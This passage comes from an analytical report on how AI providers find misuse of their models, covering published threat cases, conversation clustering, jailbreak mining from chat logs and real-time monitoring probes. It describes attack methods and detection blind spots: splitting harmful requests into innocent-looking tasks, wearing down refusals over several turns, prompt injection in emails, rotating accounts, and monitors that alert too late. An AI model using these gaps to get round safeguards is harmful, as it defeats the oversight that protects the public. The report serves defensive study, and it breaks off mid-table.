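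OpenAI banned the account. The misuse of ChatGPT was not new, since the user's activity led to a website that OpenAI had already tied to a Chinese operation in May 2024. The case was still one of the most informative that any lab has published, because the logs described a whole organisation that did most of its work outside ChatGPT. ChatGPT had refused to help plan the campaign, but only the user's later, harmless-looking request for editing showed that the campaign was running.

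OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the same kind of trace. Accounts in a China-origin campaign had ChatGPT edit work reports that revealed how the accounts tried to avoid detection. In another case, which OpenAI announced in October 2026, Russian accounts appeared to use the chatbot mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

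The Russian operation ran a front called the Social Research Center, which recruited people in Latin America to do research. OpenAI believes they did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the recruits, not AI, wrote much of what the centre published. A filter for machine-written propaganda would therefore have found little in that material. The Iranian operation was more conventional, with seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

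Fake institutes were a known tactic by October. In August, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described an earlier pro-Russian operation that promoted a think tank and used real researchers' names. The Social Research Center therefore seems to be another actor's use of the same tactic, though paying unwitting people to do real research makes such a front harder to spot.

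Based on this, an analyst could hypothesize that someone running a covert campaign will ask for help with a progress report that lists accounts, posts and results. Such reports may overstate the results, because people exaggerate to their bosses. NPR reports that OpenAI therefore checked the claimed results independently and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

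### What made investigators look

Anthropic's reports of August 2025 and September 2026 contain 53 cases between them, counting each distillation lab separately. This is how the company says it first came across them:

| Report and subject | Cases | Tip or public report | Automated detection | Hunt or "investigation" | No lead named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, all subjects | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
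| September 2026: cyber operations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Influence operations | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Biological research | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Dating-app fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distillation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **53** | **4** | **5** | **11** | **33** |

For 33 of the 53 cases, or 62%, a reader can't tell what came first. The 11 in the hunting column are uncertain too, because nine of them are classified on the basis of phrases such as "internal investigations", which could cover an inquiry that started with an alert. Of the nine, the weapons cases are the most likely to be hunts. Anthropic says it found four of them during investigations into suspected weapons development, which suggests that it was investigating the topic before it identified the accounts.

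Tips helped Anthropic find misuse that it could hardly have detected from the text of conversations. Its August 2025 report covers North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic classed 61% of their activity as front-end web development, and some of their questions were as innocent as how to use Outlook. It found the first accounts through public reporting and more through privately shared intelligence. Fraudulent remote work was a known harm, but workers who apparently couldn't do the job without a chatbot were new. Anthropic responded by improving its tools for matching outside indicators, such as known addresses, against activity on its service.

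Such matching can work very well. Automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean malware group had created in October 2024, before any of them had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. (This is an existing rule catching a known actor, so it tells us nothing about hunting.)

Companies also warn each other about misuse. After OpenAI shared a warning about repeat offenders on its own platform, Anthropic found a Kenyan operation that mass-produced political tweets. Anthropic then built a detector for the operation's patterns of behavior.

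In one biological case, an alert led investigators to misuse that no rule had flagged. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic's investigators looked further because the work was meant for a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform hid their conversations by using zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. The operator returned within days of being banned and later sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models.

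Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm. Intent is also uncertain in the one broad log search that its September report describes, which is the closest the report comes to a retrospective hunt. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Even in this population, which was chosen for suspicion, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both harmful and beneficial use.

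The lack of information about what prompted each investigation matters most in the surveillance cases, where existing safeguards often failed. Claude refused nine of one Iranian actor's ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the actor split the work into small programming tasks over several sessions. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to engineer a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic also admits that Claude helped one Chinese security operation over many sessions without intervention. Other companies would benefit from knowing what eventually drew investigators to each of these accounts.

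### The study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyse. Together, these accounts might show a trend, which individual cases can't. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. The accounts used 482 distinct techniques and sub-techniques, with a median of 16 per account.

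Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study, puts the share at 67.3% and gives writing malware as an example. In the full study, that figure (560 of 832 accounts) covers malware development alone. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move through a network they had already entered.

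Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. They added the points because multiplying them would give a score of zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim.

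Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The share of riskier accounts went from 33.5% to 56.1%, or from about 0.50 to about 1.28 for every low-risk account. If the attackers hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for one year, but Anthropic began building its classifier for GTG-2002's kind of activity in August 2025, around the start of the study's second half. Better detection and a change in the attackers probably both contributed to the rise.

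The figures also can't show whether there are more attackers than before, although Guru and colleagues say there are, because a share of the selected accounts can rise while the total falls. The selection may also favour people who use coding agents, whose logs contain more detail. This could partly explain why Claude Code appears in so many of the accounts.

The study is more convincing on ATT&CK's lack of an entry for agents that chain techniques together. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. A hunter who ranked accounts by number of techniques would have missed the most dangerous one. The operator's skill is a poor guide too. According to Anthropic, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

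Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic responded by updating its classifiers for the techniques that high-scoring accounts favoured and expanding its probes, small detectors that typically read a model's internal activity. Its most capable models now block some requests outright, including ransomware development and mass data theft. For work that both attackers and defenders do, a programme verifies who is asking. Anthropic is also discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover autonomous behaviour.

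### How new the misuse is

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how threat actors use AI. In October 2025, OpenAI said that threat actors mostly add AI to methods they already have. Anthropic's 2026 reports describe agents that run whole operations for hours or days with little supervision.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic also says that the attacks are familiar and that none of the operations it describes depended on a wholly new technique. It thinks the economics have changed, because agents now do the labour that used to require a team. In one extortion case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Whether that counts as new depends on whether a tactic is defined by its steps or by who carries them out and how fast. The second definition is more useful for writing detection rules,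 since a rule designed to detect a person asking a chatbot for advice may miss an agent carrying out an attack.

The companies also see different customers. The case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report concern scams, influence operations and attempts to deceive officials, where AI mostly writes and translates. Anthropic's cyber cases come largely from users of a coding agent, so each company could be right about its own logs. Since then, OpenAI has also reported what appeared to be a new tactic. Its June 2026 report describes fake American and Chinese immigrant personas encouraging an influencer to criticise the United States.

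According to Anthropic's evidence, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

On the grades used here, nearly all the published cases involve new actors using known tactics or new tactics causing known harms. Covert distillation may once have been a harm that nobody had listed, but by 2026 it had a name, a policy and its own classifiers. The reports therefore give good evidence that investigators find new methods, but very little that they find new kinds of harm. New kinds of harm may be rare, or investigators may tend to find what their policies already describe.

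### Who is missing from the reports

Companies decide which cases to publish, and their interests affect that choice, though this doesn't make the published facts wrong. Reporting a foiled spy ring makes a company look vigilant, while reporting one it noticed only after a newspaper did is embarrassing. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing several cases in which its safeguards failed. It also has a commercial interest in the distillation cases, where it is the victim, and it uses the biological cases to argue for data retention and for checks on who its users are.

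The reports also depend heavily on what misusers typed, so investigators can be fairly sure what an account asked a model to do but much less sure what happened next. OpenAI warns that its main evidence about one romance scam is the scammers' own messages, which suggested they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

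The biggest gap is the misuse that nobody detected. Outside tips can help estimate how much there is, because some reveal operations that the provider had missed. Suppose outsiders report 20 operations on a service and the provider had already found 5. Its methods then catch roughly a quarter of such operations, so if it has found 40 in total, there are probably about 160. The true number would be higher if careful operators escape both the provider and the outsiders. That seems likely, since journalists and researchers mostly notice operations that have gone public.

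Anthropic's reports include four cases that began with a tip or public reporting. They don't give the number of other tips about accounts the company had already caught, so nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation. The company could publish that number without revealing anything about its methods or users.

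## Clustering and mining conversations for unlisted misuse

An analyst with no alert, tip or hypothesis can still use software to group similar conversations, then look for groups that suggest misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this and, unlike the threat reports, gives enough detail for another company to copy the method. Anthropic renamed the Clio system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but the research on it uses the older name.

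### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Ordinary code counts the turns. A model identifies the language and writes a short summary that answers a set question, such as what the user wanted. For example, one user in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, asked for a caption for a video on why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio's summary described a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing, so it lost the specific focus on video marketing at this first step.

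Clio next turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings into *k* clusters. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be many thousands. The algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. It puts every conversation in a cluster, even if the conversation fits none of them well.

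A model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description for it. The video caption went into a cluster about writing social media captions on diverse topics. Clio also groups the clusters into broader ones, then groups those again, so analysts don't have to read thousands of titles. The caption cluster sits under social media content, which sits under digital marketing. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree, and can colour the clusters by size, growth, language or safety classifier scores.

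Whether someone searching for misuse finds it can depend heavily on what the summarising model is asked to describe. A spammer's requests about fifty different products will be spread across many clusters if the model is asked about the topic, but may end up in the same cluster if it is asked about the user's prompting style.

For general research, Clio discards small clusters and tries to remove private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) attacks these protections. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

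### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages across 20 known categories, such as financial planning. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations, covering 18 more harmful categories such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations.

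So Clio did worse on the kind of data that matters most when searching for misuse, though 84% is still useful. A bigger problem is that this test supplied the list of categories, and Clio only had to match its clusters to them. No such list exists for misuse that no one has thought of. When Clio generated its own categories, the results were mostly sensible but less precise. For instance, it filed many questions about geopolitics under explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

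People also checked each step separately. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. Of the clusters made from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, 96% had accurate titles. The inaccurate titles were usually too vague about the type of harm, which could lead an analyst searching for misuse to skip the cluster.

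Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, $45 of which paid for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to read and summarise each conversation. At the same rate, the 10 million conversations in the rental-fraud example would cost just under $5,000, a trivial amount for a large provider. But the estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. An agent session of 200,000 tokens would cost about five cents to read, or a hundred times as much as a conversation of average length.

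The time analysts spend on review is harder to reduce. The estimate also assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, so 10 million conversations would produce 100,000 clusters. The hierarchy helps an analyst get through them, but only if the parent of a bad cluster also looks suspicious.

### What Anthropic found with it

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post published with the paper, dates the first to late September 2024. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Somebody was using automated accounts to produce spam that would rank well in search results. The coordination broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did, since many honest businesses want keywords.

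In the second case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts each time. It doesn't generally ban anyone for a single explicit conversation, but it removed the role-play accounts because they were acting together.

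Several of these operations used formats that simple text matching would have missed, according to Tamkin and colleagues. Clio grouped them anyway because it compares meanings.

Simple matching is still useful, especially when combined with timing. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for hidden coordination in public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One identical message, an instruction to create cryptocurrency tokens, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The paper also compared when accounts posted, using ten-minute windows. In 160 pairs, both accounts posted in more than half of the windows in which either did. A provider could run the same check on the accounts in a suspicious cluster to help tell coordinated accounts from separate customers who happen to want the same thing.

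The three cases don't rank very high on the grades of novelty used earlier. Anthropic already prohibited all of this activity, and networks of automated accounts are an old method. The main thing the existing rules lacked was a view of activity across accounts, which Clio provided. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts were involved or how long each operation had been running, so readers can't tell how long detection took.

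Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Claude picked out conversations that used this ability, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues write that the results helped staff refine safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't name any unforeseen harm. Sumers and colleagues, who monitored the same feature with their own system, found little serious misuse. The worst they saw, apart from activity by known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

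In the months before the US elections of November 2024, Claude selected conversations about American politics and voting for Clio to cluster. Some clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and, in some cases, banned accounts. Although the search was for unknown harms, most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited.

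Selecting by topic was still a good choice because it included all conversations about the elections, even those no classifier had flagged.

### Using clusters to find gaps in the rules

Clio may be more valuable for checking existing rules than for discovering new harms. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each cluster, they calculated the average score and the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

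The two numbers had a correlation of *r* = 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The clusters that depart from the trend are worth reading, because a high concern score with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing misuse, and a low score with many flags suggests that they are flagging innocent users.

Comparing a model's results with a classifier's works better for whole clusters than for single conversations. Results for a single conversation can differ for many reasons, often accidental, and these differences tend to cancel out in an average. If the results differ across an entire cluster, either the model or the classifier is probably wrong about that kind of request.

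The comparison showed that the classifiers often failed to flag sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics.

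These figures don't mean that 69% of the violations in the role-play cluster got through. Some of the conversations may have been within the rules, Claude may have refused to take part in others, and Anthropic has other classifiers that weren't part of the comparison. The translation gap is more useful to a rule-writer than either percentage, because it is evidence of a specific kind of request the classifiers handle badly.

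Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as the correct answer, which puts a lot of trust in the model. The model's ranking of 200 conversations agreed well with human reviewers' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.84), but half of those conversations came from traffic that Anthropic's tools had already flagged. If the model and the classifiers both miss the same kind of misuse, the cluster containing it will score low on both measures and look harmless.

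Averages can also hide a small amount of serious misuse. If a cluster holds 200 letters to tenants, and five are fraudulent and score 5 while the rest score 1, the average is 1.1. The researchers left clusters that scored below 1.75 off their published chart to keep it readable, so this cluster would appear only if nearly a fifth of its letters were fraudulent.

### Rare cases, and what Anthropic has built since

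The method's main limit is that it only finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, however serious the consequences. If one person asks for help with a weapon, k-means will assign that conversation to a cluster of conversations about something else.

Even a modest campaign may be too small to form its own cluster. The rental fraud made up 400 of 10 million conversations. A random sample of 500,000 would contain about 20 of them, probably mixed in with letters from honest landlords, and the cluster's title would describe the honest majority. Running Clio on all 10 million would help, because 400 letters could fill four clusters of 100, but only if the summaries mentioned the request for a deposit before a viewing. If they just described a letter to a prospective tenant, the fraud would stay hidden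 at any sample size.

Hierarchical summarisation, the user-by-user monitoring that Sumers and colleagues described in February 2025, covers part of this gap. Its report on a user cites representative interactions, so a reviewer can check the claims against the original text. Reviewers also read a random sample of the user's prompts and may catch something the summary left out. People who checked individual summaries judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm.

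This system can detect misuse that involves only a few accounts, but it can overlook misuse spread over many, such as the search-engine spam. The two methods miss different cases, so it makes sense to run both.

By August 2025, Anthropic was using hierarchical summarisation for potentially harmful cyber activity as well as computer use. Its threat intelligence staff also checked signs such as sudden spikes in an account's activity against typical usage. That could help with the stolen API keys described earlier.

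### Mining public conversations for jailbreaks

Outside researchers have had little access to providers' logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three external groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, but Anthropic ran the data collection. Most other researchers have to rely on public datasets, which Anthropic notes are skewed towards casual use.

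Two of these datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, have been popular with people studying jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety restrictions. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that attempts are typically more common in such data than on commercial services because the public platforms offer anonymity. This makes the datasets a convenient place to practise finding jailbreaks but a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere.

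*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) mined both datasets for jailbreak tactics. The researchers began with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the answer. To remove blunt requests that contained no trick, they ran the prompts through a model with only light safety training and kept those that drew a harmful answer, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard. This left 16,850 prompts.

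The researchers read about 200 of the prompts by hand and defined 35 tactics. For every prompt in the set, GPT-4 then extracted the plain request underneath, identified any known tactics and proposed new ones, with an excerpt and a definition for each. This produced 105,438 items, many of them the same idea in different words. The researchers embedded the definitions and merged those that were sufficiently similar, leaving 5,688 clusters.

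The number of distinct tactics depends on the number of prompts and on the similarity threshold, since a looser threshold would have merged more of them. The same process produced 510 clusters from a collection of 666 published jailbreak prompts. The chat logs produced 11 times as many clusters, but from 25 times as many prompts.

The cluster counts are better evidence that the logs contained tactics still to be found. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat alone gave 3,903. Together they gave 5,688, only 741 fewer than the sum, so most tactics seem to have turned up in only one dataset. A third set of logs would probably have added many more.

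By combining the mined tactics, the researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 on about 80% of test requests, roughly the same as PAIR, an existing automated method. Their method was better at finding varied attacks. Averaged over the tasks of finding one to five different successful attacks within 30 tries, its success rate was 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR. They then built a set of 262,000 synthetic training examples to teach models to resist jailbreaks. The set includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so that models don't learn to refuse everything that looks odd.

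JailbreakHunter, a visual tool by Jin and colleagues, takes a slower approach that leaves more of the work to people. It has three levels. The analyst first sees a map of conversations alongside 666 known jailbreak prompts, with colours showing where attacks often succeeded. Selecting a conversation shows its turns and marks those the moderation filter flagged. Selecting a turn shows the five most similar known prompts for comparison.

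In the first of the paper's two case studies, a safety researcher filtered LMSYS-Chat-1M down to 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. On the map, one region far from the known prompts held 28 conversations, and the tool counted 25 of them as successful jailbreaks. The researcher concluded that they used a type of prompt missing from the reference collection. A web search then showed that another paper had already documented it. A tactic can look new merely because the comparison list is short, and a provider that compares a discovery only with its own rules can likewise mistake a known tactic for a new one.

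The second researcher started with something closer to a hypothesis and searched WildChat for conversations where the model had apparently refused at first but later produced flagged content. He found 503. Reading a few of them revealed ways to wear down a refusal over several turns, which a check of single prompts could easily miss. Few conversations in a large dataset fit this description, so the filter saved a lot of reading.

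All nine experts who tried JailbreakHunter found jailbreak prompts with it, and eight agreed that it made the task easy. These results are encouraging, but two of the nine had helped set the tool's requirements, and the evaluation had no comparison group working without it. Jailbreaks are common in these datasets, so a patient reader using keyword search might also have found some.

### The trouble with starting from flagged conversations

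Both projects relied on a moderation filter to decide where to look. This is an efficient way to find jailbreaks in a million conversations, but it biases the search towards harms the filter already recognises. The researchers could discover a new way to obtain forbidden content (the second grade of novelty), but had little chance of discovering a new kind of harm.

WildTeaming accepted conversations in which the filter had flagged only the answer, because the filter misses subtle prompts. This approach can catch a disguised request that leads to openly harmful text, but not a rental-fraud letter, because neither the request nor the answer contains anything the filter would flag.

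*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) illustrates how much a single detector can miss. The study compared a list of abusive and coercive expressions with a moderation system's harassment flags across 1.5 million user turns. The two agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The word list caught attempts to override the model's restrictions that the moderation system missed because they contained no toxic language.

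Neither detector was very accurate. When the moderation system flagged a turn, the user was being hostile to the assistant only 8.1% of the time. Requiring both detectors to agree raised this to 35%, but would discard everything that only one of them flagged. It seems better to use agreement to decide what to read first, and to include a random sample of unflagged conversations in the search.

### Labelling a whole log by its clusters

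*LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) avoids this bias by clustering a system's entire history before anyone decides what is harmful. It embeds each prompt together with its answer, compresses the embeddings from 1,024 numbers to 10, and groups them with the HDBSCAN algorithm. HDBSCAN finds dense regions and sets aside the conversations between them as outliers, whereas k-means forces every conversation into a cluster.

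A person then labels a few representative conversations from each cluster as safe or malicious, and the software copies the label to the rest of the cluster. The person labels each outlier separately. Finally, the labelled conversations serve as training data for a small, fast classifier that can check new conversations.

Panebianco and colleagues tested the clustering on three datasets. ToxicChat contains conversations from a public chatbot demo, the second dataset comes from OpenAI's work on moderation, and they made the third to study leaks of personal data from a company's documents. Purity is the share of conversations that belong to the majority class of their cluster, so a purity of 1 means that no cluster mixed safe and malicious conversations.

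| Dataset | Size | Purity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10,166 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI moderation | 1,680 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Personal data leaks | 1,048 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The purity of 0.97 is only 0.05 above what putting everything into one cluster would score, because about 92% of ToxicChat is safe. Recall is a better guide. LeakSealer found 75% of the toxic conversations, while Llama Guard found 38% with slightly lower precision. On the OpenAI data, however, Llama Guard had higher precision and recall.

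The precision would also be far lower on a provider's logs. On ToxicChat, LeakSealer wrongly flags about 1.7% of safe conversations. If its detection and false-positive rates were the same for the rental fraud, it would catch 300 of the 400 letters and flag about 173,000 harmless conversations.

Panebianco and colleagues simulated the human labeller in their experiments by using the datasets' correct labels, so the results assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake. A real reviewer would also have many outliers to read. In a sample report on 5,083 ToxicChat conversations, the software produced 22 clusters and 393 outliers. At the same rate, 10 million conversations would produce about 770,000 outliers, which would take more than 25,000 hours to read at two minutes each. The rate would probably be lower in a larger log, where an unusual request is more likely to resemble others. HDBSCAN can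 isolate rare cases that k-means would hide in larger clusters, but it still leaves people with many outliers to review, most of them harmless.

Cluster labels can also mislead. The largest cluster in the sample report holds 2,048 conversations, or 40% of the total. The report used a coarser setting than the main experiments so that the clusters would be easy to draw. The cluster's keywords include a person's name, "details" and "information", and Panebianco and colleagues read it as an attempt to obtain information about individuals. But 40% of conversations with a chatbot demo probably didn't have that aim. More likely, the keywords describe the few conversations chosen to represent the cluster. If a reviewer marked this cluster as malicious, the software would apply that label to hundreds of innocent conversations and then train the new classifier on them.

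That classifier did well on conversations it hadn't seen, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.63 on ToxicChat. But the researchers split the data at random, so the training and test sets contained the same mixture of attacks. To catch new tactics, they propose clustering recent conversations again and having a person review the representatives and outliers. Training on one month's logs and testing on a later month's would show how much the classifier misses between updates.

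## Real-time blocking and later search compared

Unlike a search of old logs, real-time blocking can stop misuse before it does any damage. But a real-time monitor must work within moments, usually checks one conversation at a time, and is built to detect the kinds of misuse its makers already knew about. Researchers have tested such monitors under controlled conditions. AI companies haven't published comparable tests of their log searches, so the evidence on later search consists mostly of dates in threat reports.

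### A probe inside the model

Reflection AI has built the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors its large language model, Beam, for computer crime. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the probe with the more familiar text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. A text monitor can be precise, but calling one at every step of a long agent session is slow and expensive. The probe instead reads Beam's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Beam computes them anyway, so reading them adds little work.

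For each token, the probe compresses the activations from selected layers of Beam into a shorter list of numbers. A small recurrent network combines this list with a running summary of the conversation so far, and the probe turns the result into a harm score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene mid-answer. The score should fall when Beam refuses a harmful request, so that the refusal can go through. The whole probe has only about 350,000 trainable parameters.

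The training data contained more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, where each chunk was a single request, action or explanation. Some sessions came from vendors and real deployments, and an AI agent playing the attacker generated others. It could send Beam messages, change the results that Beam's tools returned, or go back to an earlier point and try again. In a trial, the attacker got past Beam's defences on 84% of 100 harmful objectives within 256 queries each, while PAIR, an older automated method, succeeded on 54%.

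A language model judge supplied the labels. For each chunk, it answered a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy, taking the earlier conversation into account. When it was uncertain, it could try both answers, and it labelled the chunk only if every path led to the same verdict.

Alfano and colleagues then set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless but challenging validation sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new sessions, while a text monitor using the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra GPU slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

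They also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. By that measure, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. A replayed attack can't adapt when it is blocked, so a live attacker would probably succeed more often.

These are strong results for a monitor that takes so little compute. Part of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 may come from training, since it learned from the same kind of labels that the researchers used to grade it. The 93.1% is also a share of chunks, not of attacks. A long break-in contains many harmful chunks, so the probe would probably flag at least one in nearly every case. Preventing harm, though, depends on whether the flag comes before the data is stolen, which the 93.1% doesn't measure.

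### Alerts that come too early or too late

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built a test of alert timing from about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. Each harmful transcript has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent at message 25 commits to sending a phishing email. It then collects passwords, logs in with them, and at message 68 mails the stolen data to the attacker. An alert at message 1 is early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 is late because the attacker already has the data.

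The benchmark covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes matching harmless transcripts, versions in which the agent refuses, and versions of the decomposition attacks with harmless requests mixed in. One model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's side of the conversations, and in the decomposition transcripts it also made up the tool results.

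Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. Monitors that evaluated the agent's actions distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones very well, with an AUC of 0.95 for decomposition and 0.99 for injection. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that evaluated the content of messages had an AUC of 0.52 on injection.

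The timing was much worse. Every monitor did poorly at raising its first alert within the window for decomposition attacks, even though the median window was ten messages long, compared with two for injection. Presumably the evidence builds up gradually when a user splits a request across messages, and no single message reveals the plan.

An alert that comes too late to block misuse would still be a success for a hunter searching stored logs, who mainly wants to learn that the tactic exists. Some monitors that are too slow for blocking may therefore be good tools for searching logs.

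In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off between speed and thoroughness when they monitored models solving mathematics problems. A simple monitor, which raised an alarm when a safety score dropped below a fixed threshold, flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More elaborate monitors caught more of the wrong solutions but flagged them much later.

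### What the tests leave out

The test can't penalise a monitor for missing misuse that Reflection AI's policy questions don't cover. The judge would label that misuse harmless, so a probe that let it through would be scored as correct. The test also leaves out chunks that the judge couldn't clearly label, which are the ones most likely to appear in both legitimate security testing and real attacks.

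Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know every harmful intent in advance, so any written safety specification is incomplete and benchmark results probably overestimate real safety.

Statistical guarantees for real-time blocking don't cover new tactics. Schirmer and colleagues use labelled examples to choose a threshold that is guaranteed to keep the false alarm rate below a set limit. They can also guarantee a limit on missed detections, but both guarantees depend on live traffic resembling the examples, and traffic from someone using a new tactic doesn't. Their experiments show how much the choice of examples matters. A detector trained on one dataset's own training examples caught nearly all the harmful outputs in that dataset, while Llama Guard, which had no such training for the conversations it was tested on, caught fewer than 80%.

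None of the three studies tests misuse spread over several accounts. The Iris probe uses earlier parts of a conversation, and Pramod and colleagues' monitors can read a whole transcript, but neither can link conversations from different accounts. Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news. His software asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts each time. This repeated request would stand out in a search across accounts, while a monitor watching one account would have to recognise the stories as false.

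### How long real operations lasted

Calculating a detection delay requires the dates of the first misuse and the first action against it, but none of the case studies in the text of Anthropic's September 2026 report gives both. The table lists the relevant information from Anthropic's reports. It also includes two limits inferred from the 2026 report's coverage period, which includes operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

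| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
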